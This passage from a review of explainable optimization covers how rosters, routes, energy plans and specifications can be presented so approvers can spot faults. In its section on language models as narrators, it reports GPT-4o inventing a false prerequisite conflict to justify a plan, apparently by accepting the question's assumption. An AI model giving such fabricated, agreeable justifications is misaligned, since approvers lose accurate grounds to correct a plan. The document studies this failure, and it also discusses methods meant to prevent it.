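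That map has 538 junctions and 1,287 road segments, with traffic speeds recorded every 15 minutes in the spring of 2017. For each of 50 randomly chosen moments, the software compared possible routes with the routes for the five most similar moments at around the same time of day. The route closest to the earlier ones took less than 3% longer than the fastest route. The fastest route was already fairly familiar, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is the closest match any route could achieve.

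Choosing a more familiar route added more travel time in an artificial network of two grids joined by three bridges. The fastest route scored about 0.7 for familiarity, and raising the score above 0.9 added around 20% to the travel time. When the software compared only which bridges the routes used, a perfect score added about 10% on average. In most runs it added nothing, because the fastest route already used the same bridges as before.

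One likely reason for the difference is that the artificial traffic was much less predictable. Average travel times on its roads ranged from 0 to 2, and the random changes had a standard deviation of 2. An old route is a poor guide when conditions change that much, so familiar plans should add less cost for a firm with stable demand than for one whose orders change completely every week.

However, the Chicago result probably understates the added cost of a familiar plan. The "past plans" were routes that a computer had found to be fastest in earlier traffic, all with the same top score. Nobody had accepted or driven them. A real firm's records also contain old habits, compromises and mistakes, and staying close to those could add far more than 3%.

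Real records could also be more useful to an approver than a route that exists only in a computer, because they show what happened when a plan was used. If Ana had worked nights last month, the accounts would contain the taxi bill, and the manager could give that roster a negative score. But staff can accept an arrangement that is unfair to one of them, and the paper warns that relying on the same past plans could keep giving the same people the unpopular shifts. It suggests adjusting the scores to steer new plans away from past plans that were unpopular or recent.

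A bad choice of features can make any plan look familiar. The paper's example is comparing routes by whether they use a road leaving the starting point. Every route does, so they all get a perfect score. The manager would learn just as little from hearing that the new roster has one person on each shift, like last week's.

Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Selection for Data-Driven Explainable Optimization*, look for a small set of features such that situations that match on them have similar best plans. They prove that finding the best set is NP-complete. With only 20 past situations, their solver often still had an optimality gap of 80–90% after an hour, so they used a simpler search that swaps features in and out as long as the result improves.

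The experiments again used Chicago traffic, but the software ignored travel time and chose the most familiar route. In the city centre, comparing situations on a few selected features often gave faster routes than comparing the traffic on every road. For a trip across the whole city, comparing traffic totals for a few areas did almost as well as comparing all the roads. For a trip within the lower part of the map, the selected areas did better because traffic elsewhere made the comparison of all the roads misleading.

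A shorter list of features can therefore make a plan both cheaper and easier to check. But this method selects features that predict which route is fastest, and a dispatcher worried about noise outside a school might need different ones.

### Simple rules for choosing among prepared plans

In another approach, by Goerigk and Hartisch, a firm prepares a few plans in advance and publishes a simple rule for when to use each. The rule is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. In their example, a manager has to choose two of five projects whose costs vary, and two questions are enough to choose among four prepared plans.

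| | Project 3 costs 6 or less | Project 3 costs more than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Project 2 costs 5.5 or less | Choose 2 and 3 | Choose 2 and 5 |
| Project 2 costs more than 5.5 | Choose 3 and 5 | Choose 1 and 5 |

Over the ten cost scenarios in the example, the rule's choices cost 63 in total. Choosing the cheapest pair of projects in every scenario would cost 53, so the checkable rule adds 10, or 19%. The best single pair to use in all ten scenarios, projects 3 and 5, would cost 93.

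Goerigk and Hartisch report their experimental results on a different scale, as the percentage of the gap between the best fixed plan and the ideal that the rule closes. In the example, the gap is 40 and the rule closes 30 of it, or 75%. The same rule is 19% more expensive than the ideal, and an approver who hears only one of these figures could easily get the wrong impression.

On artificial road networks, they compared the rule with an unrestricted choice, which always uses whichever of its prepared routes is fastest on the day. With four routes and enough training data, the rule came within about three percentage points of the unrestricted choice on new traffic. With two routes, there was no difference. The comparison favoured the rule because the search for the unrestricted routes got only as much time as building the rule took. On the training data, the two-route rule beat the unrestricted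 choice, which could not have happened if that search had finished.

The results for Chicago were much weaker. For 100 randomly chosen trips, rules with two routes closed 12.1% of the gap between the best fixed route and the ideal on new traffic, and rules with four closed 17.6%. How much longer the journeys took than the ideal depends on the size of that gap, which these percentages don't show. If the best fixed route takes 10% longer than the ideal, closing 12.1% of the gap leaves journeys 8.8% longer. If it takes 50% longer, they remain 44% longer.

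The Chicago figures also don't show how much of the shortfall comes from using a simple rule. Four routes may be too few for the city's traffic even with the best choice among them, the rule may pick the wrong route, or the routes may suit the training data better than later traffic. The last explains only a small part of the shortfall, since the four-route rules closed just 20.8% of the gap even on the training data. Separating the other two would require testing an unrestricted choice among four routes in Chicago, and Goerigk and Hartisch ran that comparison only on artificial networks.

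An approver may not need the decision tree. A dispatcher who has four prepared routes and today's travel times can add up the total for each route and use the lowest. This is easy to check and avoids any loss from the tree picking the wrong route. It isn't interpretable in the way Goerigk and Hartisch want, though, because nobody could predict the choice from a couple of simple questions.

The most natural questions, about the day of the week and the time of day, were the least useful. Rules limited to them closed 1.8% of the gap with two routes and 2.7% with four. The better rules mostly used the travel time on one particular road, often along the shore of Lake Michigan. "Is it before 7 a.m.?" is easier to answer, but traffic varied too much from day to day for the answer to help much in choosing the best route.

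*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce the loss by making the rule's instructions less specific. The rule lists the districts to pass through rather than every street, and the driver works out the rest. The method was tested on the Chicago map with artificial traffic, using rules that depended only on the day and time. On a scale where 0 is the best fixed route and 1 is the ideal, the district rule scored 0.86 on new traffic, while the older kind of rule scored 0.40.

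This comparison assumes that drivers always find the fastest route through the listed districts. The researchers used a solver in place of drivers, and their results on a grid with 81 junctions show how much the comparison depends on this assumption. Both kinds of rule in the table had four possible instructions.

| Number of districts | Score of the district rule | Score of the fixed-route rule |
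|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 81 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

When one district covers the whole map, the rule gives no guidance but gets a perfect score, because the simulated driver does all the optimizing. With 81 districts, the rule specifies every junction and has almost no advantage over a fixed route. Between these extremes, the rule helps only if drivers know the streets well. Goerigk and colleagues acknowledge that vaguer instructions demand more of the user, and recommend the method for people with local knowledge and the authority to decide for themselves.

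### Showing several plans instead of one

A planner can also keep the optimal plan and show the approver alternatives that cost slightly more. Researchers call this modelling to generate alternatives. The idea goes back to a 1979 paper by Downey Brill on public-sector planning. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* that citizens may disagree about the goals of such planning.

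The planner first finds the lowest possible cost and then sets a margin above it, such as 10%. Any feasible plan within the margin counts as near-optimal, and the software searches these plans for ones that differ from each other. An early method, hop-skip-jump, looks for a different plan by minimizing the use of anything that appeared in earlier plans.

For the roster, a margin of 6% allows two plans, 12% allows three, and 17% allows all six. The two cheapest differ only in whether Ana or Chloe works nights. A manager who sees them side by side has a reason to think about that difference, and so perhaps about the bus. Showing both doesn't add to the cost, since the manager can still choose the cheaper one.

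Energy planners use this approach widely. Their models can have more than 100,000 variables, but the people who approve the results usually care about a few totals, such as how much wind and solar power to build. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) applies a 10% cost margin to each of eight ways of importing fuels made with electricity, to separate the technologies that every near-optimal design needs from those a planner can replace. This would help an approver who dislikes a particular technology, because removing one that every such design needs would raise the cost by more than 10%.

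An incomplete set of alternatives can be misleading, however, because the approver may assume that nothing else is affordable. In *ORACLE*, Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) compared several methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, looking at the capacity of six kinds of power plant. One method missed an affordable design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest design it found had a lot of wind and no solar, so a minister who saw only that method's results might have concluded that a mix of all three was too expensive.

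Their own method uses two boundaries to keep track of near-optimal designs that may not have been found yet. The inner boundary surrounds the near-optimal designs found so far. Everything inside it is also near-optimal, because in this kind of model any blend of two near-optimal designs is near-optimal. The outer boundary contains every possible near-optimal design. At each step, the software takes the point within the outer boundary that is farthest from the inner one and finds the nearest near-optimal design. It then extends the inner boundary to include that design. If the point itself was not near-optimal, the software also uses a dual solution to shrink the outer boundary and exclude the point. A dual solution is the same kind of mathematical object as the prices that certified the roster.

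The distance between the boundaries limits how different an undiscovered design could be. After 30 steps, this distance was down to 1 gigawatt for any one kind of plant, and after 144 steps it was 0.1 gigawatts, which is negligible for a national plan. None of the older methods reached 1 gigawatt within 200 steps, and hop-skip-jump hardly reduced the distance at all. Some of the older methods had found most of the near-optimal designs by then, but their users couldn't tell how much was missing.

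Finding the farthest point soon became slow, taking longer at every step. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, prove that one of the outer region's corners is always a farthest point, so the software only has to check the corners. On a model of Europe's electricity system with eight capacities to explore, the original search took more than eight hours at step 94, while the new one took at most seven seconds at any of its 247 steps.

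The method doesn't carry over directly to rosters. Its guarantee depends on being able to blend two designs into another workable design, as you can with power systems. A blend of two rosters can have Ana working half an early shift and half a night shift, so a planner with whole-number decisions needs a different method.

Vågerö and colleagues let residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement with an isolated power system, explore near-optimal energy designs. They calculated 56,050 designs costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. The count mainly reflects how many they chose to sample, since capacities can vary continuously. A margin of 125% is large for designs called "near-optimal", but it gave residents a wide choice, and 126 of them used sliders to set the investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen, while the screen showed the effects on cost, emissions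 and other measures.

Most residents invested considerably in solar power and hydrogen storage, neither of which was competitive in the cheapest design. The residents were evidently not just moving the sliders at random, because for every measure except the price of heat, those who called it a priority chose designs that did better on it, on average, than the other residents' designs.

The participants' designs cost 81% more than the cheapest on average, but when asked afterwards how much extra cost would be acceptable, they gave an average answer of 26%. Almost half had named the electricity price as a priority. Vågerö and colleagues question how well the participants understood the extra cost and who would pay it. There was no correct design to compare the answers with, but the mismatch suggests that people can see a cost on a screen without giving it much weight.

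### Simplifying a learned policy

Some optimizers produce a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. When the policy is a large neural network, an approver can't read it as a set of rules. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance drops when a simpler program imitates such a network.

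In the most basic version, the network performs a task and the simple program learns to copy its actions. In a better version, the program then performs the task and learns from the action the network would have taken in each situation. This probably works better because the program's mistakes lead it into situations the network would never have reached.

Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 simplified policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. The effect of simplicity on performance varied widely between tasks. In a spacecraft-landing game, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing performance. In the video game Pong, a decision tree gave the best trade-off between simplicity and performance, and policies needed a minimum level of simplicity to succeed. In Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each situation, no simplified policy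 reached the target score.

To measure simplicity, they rewrote every policy as a plain Python program and recorded its file size and how long it took to make one decision. These two measures can rank policies differently. A large decision tree runs quickly because each decision follows only one branch, but a person reading the whole tree has to go through every branch. A small neural network may take longer to run but fit into a shorter file.

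Kohler and colleagues also tested how long a computer takes to verify a policy. A typical question would be whether the spacecraft could ever push itself downwards when it is already close to the ground. If the verification software returns "no", it has proved that this can't happen in any situation in the range. The team generated 500 random questions for each task and timed the proofs that ended in "no". The time grew exponentially as the policies became more complex.

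This supports only the claim that simpler neural networks are faster to verify. The researchers left out decision trees, which require different software, so the experiment doesn't show whether trees are faster to verify than networks. The questions were also random, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to design a set that covers every risk.

### Simple plans can still hide a cost

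Apart from the Longyearbyen study, these experiments measure simplicity with a formula, such as the distance from old plans, the number of questions in a rule or the size of a file. None of them tests whether a person can find a fault. A plan can score well on such a formula and still have a fault, such as the missing taxi fare. Suppose Ana had also worked nights last week, but her taxi bill had not yet arrived. The optimizer's roster would then be identical to last week's, so it would have a perfect familiarity score at no added cost. The manager would probably sign it even more readily, although the fare would still be missing.

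A simple rule could make the fare just as hard to notice. "If Ana is free at night, use roster A, and otherwise use roster B" has one question and two prepared plans, so it would do well on any measure of simplicity. But it helps only if the words "Ana" and "night" remind the manager that there is no bus. A formula that counts questions doesn't measure this, so a rule about Ben would get the same score.

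Goerigk and colleagues write that simple rules make faults such as missing constraints "immediately apparent to non-experts". Their experiments included no non-experts, but the claim is plausible because people can read a short rule quickly and compare it with what they know. Kohler and colleagues cite better evidence from user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than formulas. However, someone can understand a rule and still not notice what it leaves out.

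Goerigk and Hartisch recommend testing which of these rules real decision-makers accept. In such a test, a manager who accepts the faulty roster would count as a success. A better experiment would show managers a plan that omits the taxi fare, presented as a familiar roster, a simple rule or a pair of alternatives, and count how many object to each version.

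## Explanations that answer questions about a plan

A manager who doubts the optimizer's roster can also question it. Ana worked early shifts last week, so the manager might ask why she isn't on them now. A contrastive explanation answers by comparing the proposed plan with one that makes the change the manager has in mind, in this case putting Ana on early shifts.

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to compute the answer. The software adds the wish to the model as a constraint, solves the problem again, and lists the differences between the two plans. Here the constraint is that Ana must have the early shift. Only two rosters satisfy it, and the cheaper one, last week's, costs 190. The manager learns that the change would cost 10 more and move Chloe to nights.

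A manager who knows about the taxi can now find the fault. Taking Ana off nights saves the taxi fare of 30, so a change that seems to cost 10 would save 20. The planner's dual prices already contained the same 10, but the manager would have had to know where to find it.

The method offers two levels of detail. The abstract version gives only the difference in the objective, which is 10. The full version lists the changes for each person: Ana's pay falls by 30 and Chloe's rises by 40. The full version is better for finding hidden costs, because the difference alone doesn't show who takes over the night shift. If that person also had no car, the firm would still owe a taxi. Listing changes by person can also reveal a burden that the total hides.

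Neither version can expose a wrong estimate, because the software prices both plans with the same figures. If the pay table listed Chloe's night shift at 100 when it really cost 75, the answer would still be "10 more", although the change would save 15.

### Short answers and good alternatives

Solving the problem again can rearrange the whole plan, which makes for a long list of differences. Zehtabi and colleagues therefore have the software maximize

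α × (quality of the new plan) − β × (number of changes from the original).

It finds the best plan that satisfies the wish when α is large, and the one closest to the original plan when β is large. On the roster, these aims don't conflict for any of the six pairings that the optimizer rejected, because the roster with the fewest changes is also the cheapest or tied for cheapest.

Larger problems are less convenient. Zehtabi and colleagues generated 100 questions for each of four problems and answered every question with both settings.

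| Problem | Same quality and length | Both within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing items for a shared store | 67 | 77 |
| Allocating tasks | 30 | 30 |
| Seating wedding guests | 39 | 49 |
| Routing vehicles | 9 | 33 |

They conclude that the settings make no big difference in most cases, but their figures support this only for the shared store.

The shorter answer can mislead an approver by overstating what it would cost to grant the wish. Suppose the closest plan that moves Ana off nights costs 40 more, while a plan with more changes costs only 10 more. A manager comparing these increases with the fare of 30 would reject the first plan and accept the second.

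### Satisfied users and unnoticed faults

Zehtabi and colleagues tested their explanations on 207 computer science students. Each student saw two or three situations in which a plan treated them badly, and rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the plan and how much they wanted to complain. They then received an abstract explanation, a full one, or the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", and gave both ratings again. The table gives the average ratings for the apology and the full explanation.

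| Problem | Satisfaction before | After apology | After full explanation | Wish to complain before | After apology | After full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.77 | 4.32 | 4.11 | 2.97 |
| Tasks | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.59 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.89 |
| Wedding | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.54 | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.42 |
| Vehicles | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.92 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 2.85 |

Satisfaction stayed below the midpoint of the scale, unsurprisingly, since the explanation didn't change the plan. But satisfaction rose more after the explanation than after the apology in all four problems, and the wish to complain fell more. A second study, with 40 students and graduates, brought the total to 247 people.

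These ratings measure acceptance. The participants knew only what the researchers had told them about the situation, and the researchers had not planted any faults for them to find. Fewer complaints are a benefit when a plan is good, but they could do harm on the faulty roster. If Ana hears that moving her would cost 10 and drops her complaint, her ratings would count as a success, and the manager might never learn that there is no bus.

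A study at J.P. Morgan has the same limitation. *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) presents EXPRES, a system that explains how a firm allocates a limited number of office desks. The employer ranks employees' preferences by type: first a minimum number of days in the office, then important meetings, then days with close colleagues, and finally favourite days. If someone asks why they didn't get a desk on Thursday, EXPRES picks, for each person who did, a preference that the schedule satisfied and that ranks at least as high as the questioner's. Employees preferred these explanations to ones written by people.

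Such an explanation can reveal a ranking that the approver disagrees with. It can also reveal a tie, since a reason of equal rank suggests that an equally good schedule would have given the questioner the desk. But EXPRES doesn't compute that schedule, so it can't show what else would change. Pozanco and colleagues also recommend removing coworkers' names where privacy requires it, but an explanation without names can't remind the approver of relevant facts about those people, such as that Ana has no car.

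### How long an answer should be

The evidence on length seems to conflict. In the first study by Zehtabi and colleagues, people were happier with the full explanation than with the abstract one for the wedding problem (3.23 against 2.41) and the vehicle problem (3.63 against 2.87). There was little difference for the other two problems. But Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, found that users prefer shorter explanations.

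Rachmut and colleagues study problems that several programs solve together, such as scheduling meetings when each program acts for one person. Their explanation compares the total cost of the current choice with that of an alternative. To shorten it, the software lists the alternative's costs from largest to smallest and stops once their sum reaches the current choice's total. In their example, the current choice costs 2 and the alternative costs 3 + 2 = 5. The short version stops after the 3, since an alternative that costs at least 3 is already worse than the current choice.

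The findings are compatible if people want only as many reasons as they need to be convinced. The abstract version that Zehtabi and colleagues tested contained only a number and no reasons.

However, a short answer may convince an approver without giving enough detail to check the plan. Suppose the approver knows that the current choice has an unlisted cost of 2, for a total of 4. The short version shows only that the alternative costs at least 3, so the approver can't tell which is cheaper. The long version shows that the alternative costs 5, so the current choice is still right. An approver who is looking for hidden costs needs to see the full difference in cost between the two choices, even if most users would rather not read it.

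### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to change for the optimizer to produce a plan the questioner wants. For the roster, one answer is that if Ana's night shift cost 10 more, last week's roster would be as cheap as the optimizer's. The missing fare is 30, well above that threshold, so including it would change the decision.

There is often more than one smallest change. Raising Chloe's early pay by 10 would also produce a tie, as would lowering Ana's early pay or Chloe's night pay by 10. The software could return any of the four, and an answer about Chloe's early shift is unlikely to remind anyone of a taxi. The planner can limit which inputs may change, but to choose useful ones, they need some idea of where the model might be wrong.

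*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) applies the method to electricity grids. Britain's grid operator is under pressure to explain why it sometimes uses a more expensive power source instead of a cheaper one. In the paper's small example, the cheapest of five generators runs at 234 megawatts although it could produce 500, and someone asks why it isn't producing at least 400. It would have done so if demand at one point in the network had been 190 megawatts instead of 140, because the higher demand relieves an overloaded line. A different line has the highest dual price, so someone who relied on the dual prices would probably have looked at the wrong line.

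In a second example, the optimizer chooses which generators to switch on during the day. It uses an expensive unit for the morning peak and a cheaper one in the evening. If demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 megawatts lower, the cheaper unit could have covered the morning too, because its output would not have had to rise so fast.

Counterfactuals are therefore good at exposing decisions that depend on an unreliable estimate. An approver who knows that the demand forecast is often wrong by 18 megawatts has reason to question the expensive unit. Counterfactuals are less good at revealing omissions, because the software can only vary inputs that the model contains. The taxi fare is an exception because it can be added to an existing input, Ana's night pay.

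These explanations are hard to compute. The software must find the smallest change in the inputs that makes the wanted plan optimal, and checking whether a plan is optimal is itself an optimization problem. For linear problems, conditions based on duality can replace this inner problem, but large networks are still slow to solve. On a network with 300 nodes, two standard methods both failed to produce an answer to any of 200 questions within ten minutes. A version that used past solutions to predict which limits would matter solved all of them, in under seven seconds on average.

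The faster version can overstate the change in demand required. On a 30-node network, its answers averaged 21% of peak demand, while an exact method found that 6% was enough. Fritz and Bukhsh suspect that some bounds in their formulation were too tight. An approver who saw only the 21% figure would think the decision much less sensitive to demand than it was.

Whole-number decisions make the problem harder still. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) gives the example of a district that asks why it isn't getting a health centre. The answer might be that it would have got one if its population had been 10% higher. Residents who know of a new housing estate could use that answer to challenge the plan. But finding the smallest such change belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe is harder than NP,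 even if only one constraint may vary.

Their method finds a good answer, which may not be the best. It draws random sets of inputs and checks which ones make the wanted plan optimal by solving the original problem twice for each set, once freely and once with the wish enforced, and comparing the results. It then builds a decision tree to separate the inputs that work from those that don't. Goerigk and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any constraint that the smallest change alters is one that some candidate plan only just meets. The tree splits the inputs along these boundaries, and the method looks for the nearest point in each promising region.

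They tested the method on 159 problems with 10 to 40 items, where weights and budget could change by up to 5%. On the 125 problems that all the methods solved, the new method took a median of 21 seconds, compared with 989 for an exact method. Its median change was 37, compared with 36 for the exact method. The comparison slightly favoured the new method because it could use fractional changes and the exact method could not.

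In another 13 problems, the exact method found an answer and the faster methods didn't, so a faster method's failure to find one is weak evidence that the decision is robust. A planner who relied on a faster method and reported that "no change within 5% would bring you a health centre" could be wrong.

### Formulas for how a plan responds

An approver may also want to know which inputs matter most near the current plan. On the roster, each increase of 1 in Ana's night pay adds 1 to the lowest possible total, until her night pay reaches 80 and last week's roster becomes equally cheap. Raising her early pay has no effect. These numbers are called attributions. To estimate them for a larger problem, a planner can vary the inputs slightly, solve each version, and fit a simple formula to the results.

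Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, point out that separately fitted formulas can contradict each other. In their example, the problem is to maximize x + y subject to 4x + ay ≤ 10, with x and y nonnegative. The fitted formulas are roughly x = 0.11a and y = 0.59a. At a = 4.1, they predict a plan that uses 11.7 when only 10 is available, exceeding the limit by 17%.

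The CLEMO method fits all the formulas at the same time. It adds a penalty when the predicted plan breaks a constraint, and another when the predicted objective differs from the predicted plan's value. It works with approximate solution methods as well as exact ones, because it needs only their results and a statement of the problem.

Coherent formulas can still be wrong. In the example, the best plan at a = 4.1 is x = 2.5 and y = 0, but the fitted formulas put most of the weight on y. The best plan switches abruptly from y to x when a passes 4, and a linear formula can't fit that jump. Rosters also change abruptly, so an approver should treat such formulas as a guide to which estimates to recheck. The formulas can't reveal a missing cost, because an input that isn't in the model gets no attribution.

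### Checking a schedule that someone else proposes

Sometimes the approver has a complete alternative in mind and wants to know what is wrong with it. *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) answers this question for makespan problems, where the aim is for the last worker to finish as early as possible. The paper uses abstract argumentation, a branch of logic that represents a debate as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. Each argument is a possible assignment, such as "nurse 1 does job 2". Two arguments attack each other if they assign the same job to different nurses.

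A set of arguments is "stable" if none of its members attack each other and together they attack every argument outside the set. Čyras and colleagues prove that the stable sets correspond exactly to the schedules that give each job to one nurse. If a proposed schedule isn't stable, the software can find the attack or missing attack responsible and explain it in a sentence, for example that two nurses have the same job or that nobody has job 2.

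Adjusting the attacks allows two further checks, one of which is whether moving or swapping a single job would relieve the busiest nurse. Suppose nurse 1 has a one-hour job and a two-hour job, and nurse 2 has a one-hour job. Nurse 1 finishes after three hours, and the explanation is that moving nurse 1's one-hour job to nurse 2 would let both finish after two hours.

The other check covers decisions that the user has fixed, such as giving no shifts to a nurse who is ill or assigning a task to one who volunteered for it. An approver can use it to enter local knowledge. For example, the manager could rule out nights for Ana, and the software would flag any roster that gave her one. But the manager would have to think of the bus first, and the explanation would cover only the broken rule, not a cost.

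All these checks are fast, partly because Čyras and colleagues don't try to explain optimality. A schedule can pass them and still have room for improvement. If nurse 1 has two five-hour jobs and nurse 2 has four two-hour jobs, they finish after ten and eight hours. Moving one job or swapping one job for another doesn't help, but trading one five-hour job for two two-hour jobs would let both nurses finish after nine hours.

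### Language models as narrators

Most of these methods produce lists of numbers or constraints, which a language model can turn into prose. But the model can write equally fluent prose when it has no valid explanation to report.

In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) show that a language model can explain a plan incorrectly, using a system that plans university degrees. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an optimal plan and the problem data, and asked why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 3. The course could have been in semester 3 without making the plan any worse, but GPT-4o replied that this would violate the prerequisites of later courses. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the error to language models' tendency to accept the assumptions in a question.

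This error could be especially harmful for an approver. When two plans tie on the stated objective, the approver can avoid a drawback the objective doesn't capture by switching to the other plan, with no loss on the objective. An invented reason for the proposed plan makes it look necessary when the approver could choose either.

The LLMxMIP method computes the reasons before the language model writes anything. It turns the question into a constraint and adds it to the problem, along with a requirement that the new plan be at least as good as the optimal one. If a plan can satisfy all the constraints, the answer is that the alternative is just as good. Otherwise, a solver extracts an irreducible inconsistent subsystem, which is a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The software links constraints that share a variable, labels each with a prepared sentence, and passes the resulting "graph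 of reasons" to the language model to put into words.

For example, a student might ask why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 4 of a six-semester degree. The course must come before two others that run only in spring, and at least one of those must come before a compulsory course that runs only in autumn. Taking it in semester 4 would push the spring courses to semester 6 and leave no autumn semester afterwards for the compulsory course. The model's explanation mentioned all eight reasons in the full set, but only three when the model received them as an unstructured list.

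Over a larger sample of questions, explanations based on the graph contained 84% of the reasons on average, compared with 64% for those based on the list. In a second test, on project scheduling, the figures were 85% and 69%. When there were fewer than five reasons, the list worked as well as the graph.

The missing 15% or so of reasons matter because each is a rule that someone could relax to end the conflict. If the explanation leaves out that the compulsory course runs only in autumn, nobody will think of asking the university to offer it in spring. The test counted only whether reasons appeared, so it doesn't show how often the model added false ones. Lera-Leri and colleagues ran the experiments in early 2025, and current models would probably leave out fewer reasons. A study with students is still to come.

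A more basic limitation is that LLMxMIP deliberately doesn't calculate how much worse the alternative is. Lera-Leri and colleagues cite research suggesting that people don't want numerical comparisons in explanations. But if Ana asked for the early shift, the answer would be only that no roster with her on earlies costs 180 or less. The manager would need to know that such a roster costs 10 more, to compare that with the taxi fare. The software could calculate the difference by solving the problem again, but this takes longer than finding the conflicting constraints. In the project-scheduling test, the median times were 31 seconds and 3 seconds respectively.

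### Who asks the question

One objection to every method that relies on users' questions is that it helps only people who already suspect that a better plan exists. A manager who never asks about Ana will not learn that moving her costs just 10.

The objection is partly right, but the questioner doesn't need a complete alternative and only has to dislike one part of the plan. LLMxMIP accepts questions such as "why is this course in this semester?" and translates them into a constraint that forbids that assignment. If it were combined with the method of Zehtabi and colleagues, asking "why is Ana on nights?" would make the software find the cheapest roster without Ana on nights, which is last week's roster.

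That person doesn't have to be the manager. Ana knows there is no bus, and she has good reason to ask about her own shift. If everyone affected by a plan can ask about it, their questions draw on much more knowledge than the approver has. But the approver has to see the questions as well as the answers. If the system replies only to Ana, the approver won't get the information in her question, even if the answer satisfies her.

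Software could also generate the questions automatically. The roster has only six rejected pairings, and the manager could read all six answers in a minute.

| Change | Extra pay |
|---|---|
| Ana on earlies | 10 |
| Chloe on nights | 10 |
| Ben on earlies | 20 |
| Chloe on lates | 20 |
| Ana on lates | 30 |
| Ben on nights | 30 |

The one-day schedule at Netherlands Railways, with 14,678 trips and 965 duties, would produce about 14 million answers. Sorting them by cost would help, since a small hidden cost can overturn only a close decision, but there would still be far too many to read.

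Some hidden problems in a plan don't belong to any single assignment. The monotony that led to the railway strike came from the pattern of trips within a duty. If a driver had asked why a duty included one particular trip, the software could have replaced it with another on the same line at little cost, but the duty would have been no less monotonous. To answer a question about the pattern, the software would have needed a measure of repetition, which its model lacked at the time.

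## Experiments on whether people find faults in schedules, rules and specifications

A manager can be satisfied with an explanation of one employee's shift and still approve a roster that loses money. To test whether a presentation makes plans checkable, researchers therefore have to show people both sound and faulty plans, ask them to judge each one, and score their accuracy.

Many studies collect ratings instead of testing whether people find faults, as Zehtabi and colleagues did when they measured satisfaction with contrastive explanations. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a system that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. Seventeen graduate students rated these descriptions from 1 to 5, and the ratings were about as high as those for the reference versions. The students evidently found the descriptions readable, but they weren't asked to find mistakes in them. *Supporting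 the Problem-Solving Loop* (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) likewise relied on comments from ten people who tried a delivery-routing tool and mostly liked it.

Good ratings may even be a sign that people trust an optimizer too much. In two controlled experiments reported in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, Liu, Marriott and colleagues found that feedback about the solving process led to such excessive trust. Letting people change the solutions themselves brought their trust closer to what the optimizer deserved.

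### Approving a robot's rules

Engineers often give robots rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true throughout a period or at some point within it. A set of such rules is a specification, and the robot may follow any plan that obeys it. Whoever approves a specification therefore approves every plan it allows, including plans nobody has seen.

Papers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can interpret it. In *STL* (short for signal temporal logic), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30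 starting positions, each with a specification for the blue team, and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the specification wins, some plan that obeys it loses, or no plan can obey it. Participants earned extra pay for correct answers.

Suppose a specification requires a blue player to keep away from red players and reach the flag within 20 steps. Many plans that obey the specification win, but it doesn't require the player to return home, so a plan that stops at the flag also obeys it and loses. Someone who imagines one sensible plan and sees that it wins will wrongly approve the specification.

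Participants got 13.6 of the 30 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants accepted faulty specifications more often than they rejected valid ones. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true, by a wider margin, for specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people avoid the extra effort of establishing that something is false, and that many participants stopped looking once they had found a single winning plan. For an approver, accepting a bad plan is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, because the bad plan is put into effect, while the good one usually just needs a second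 look.

The researchers presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The text version had no unfamiliar symbols, so these can't be the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications didn't significantly lower accuracy either, though all were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

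Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who knew formal methods well were very confident in both cases. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). A firm that hires an expert to check a specification should therefore not take the expert's certainty as evidence that the expert is right.

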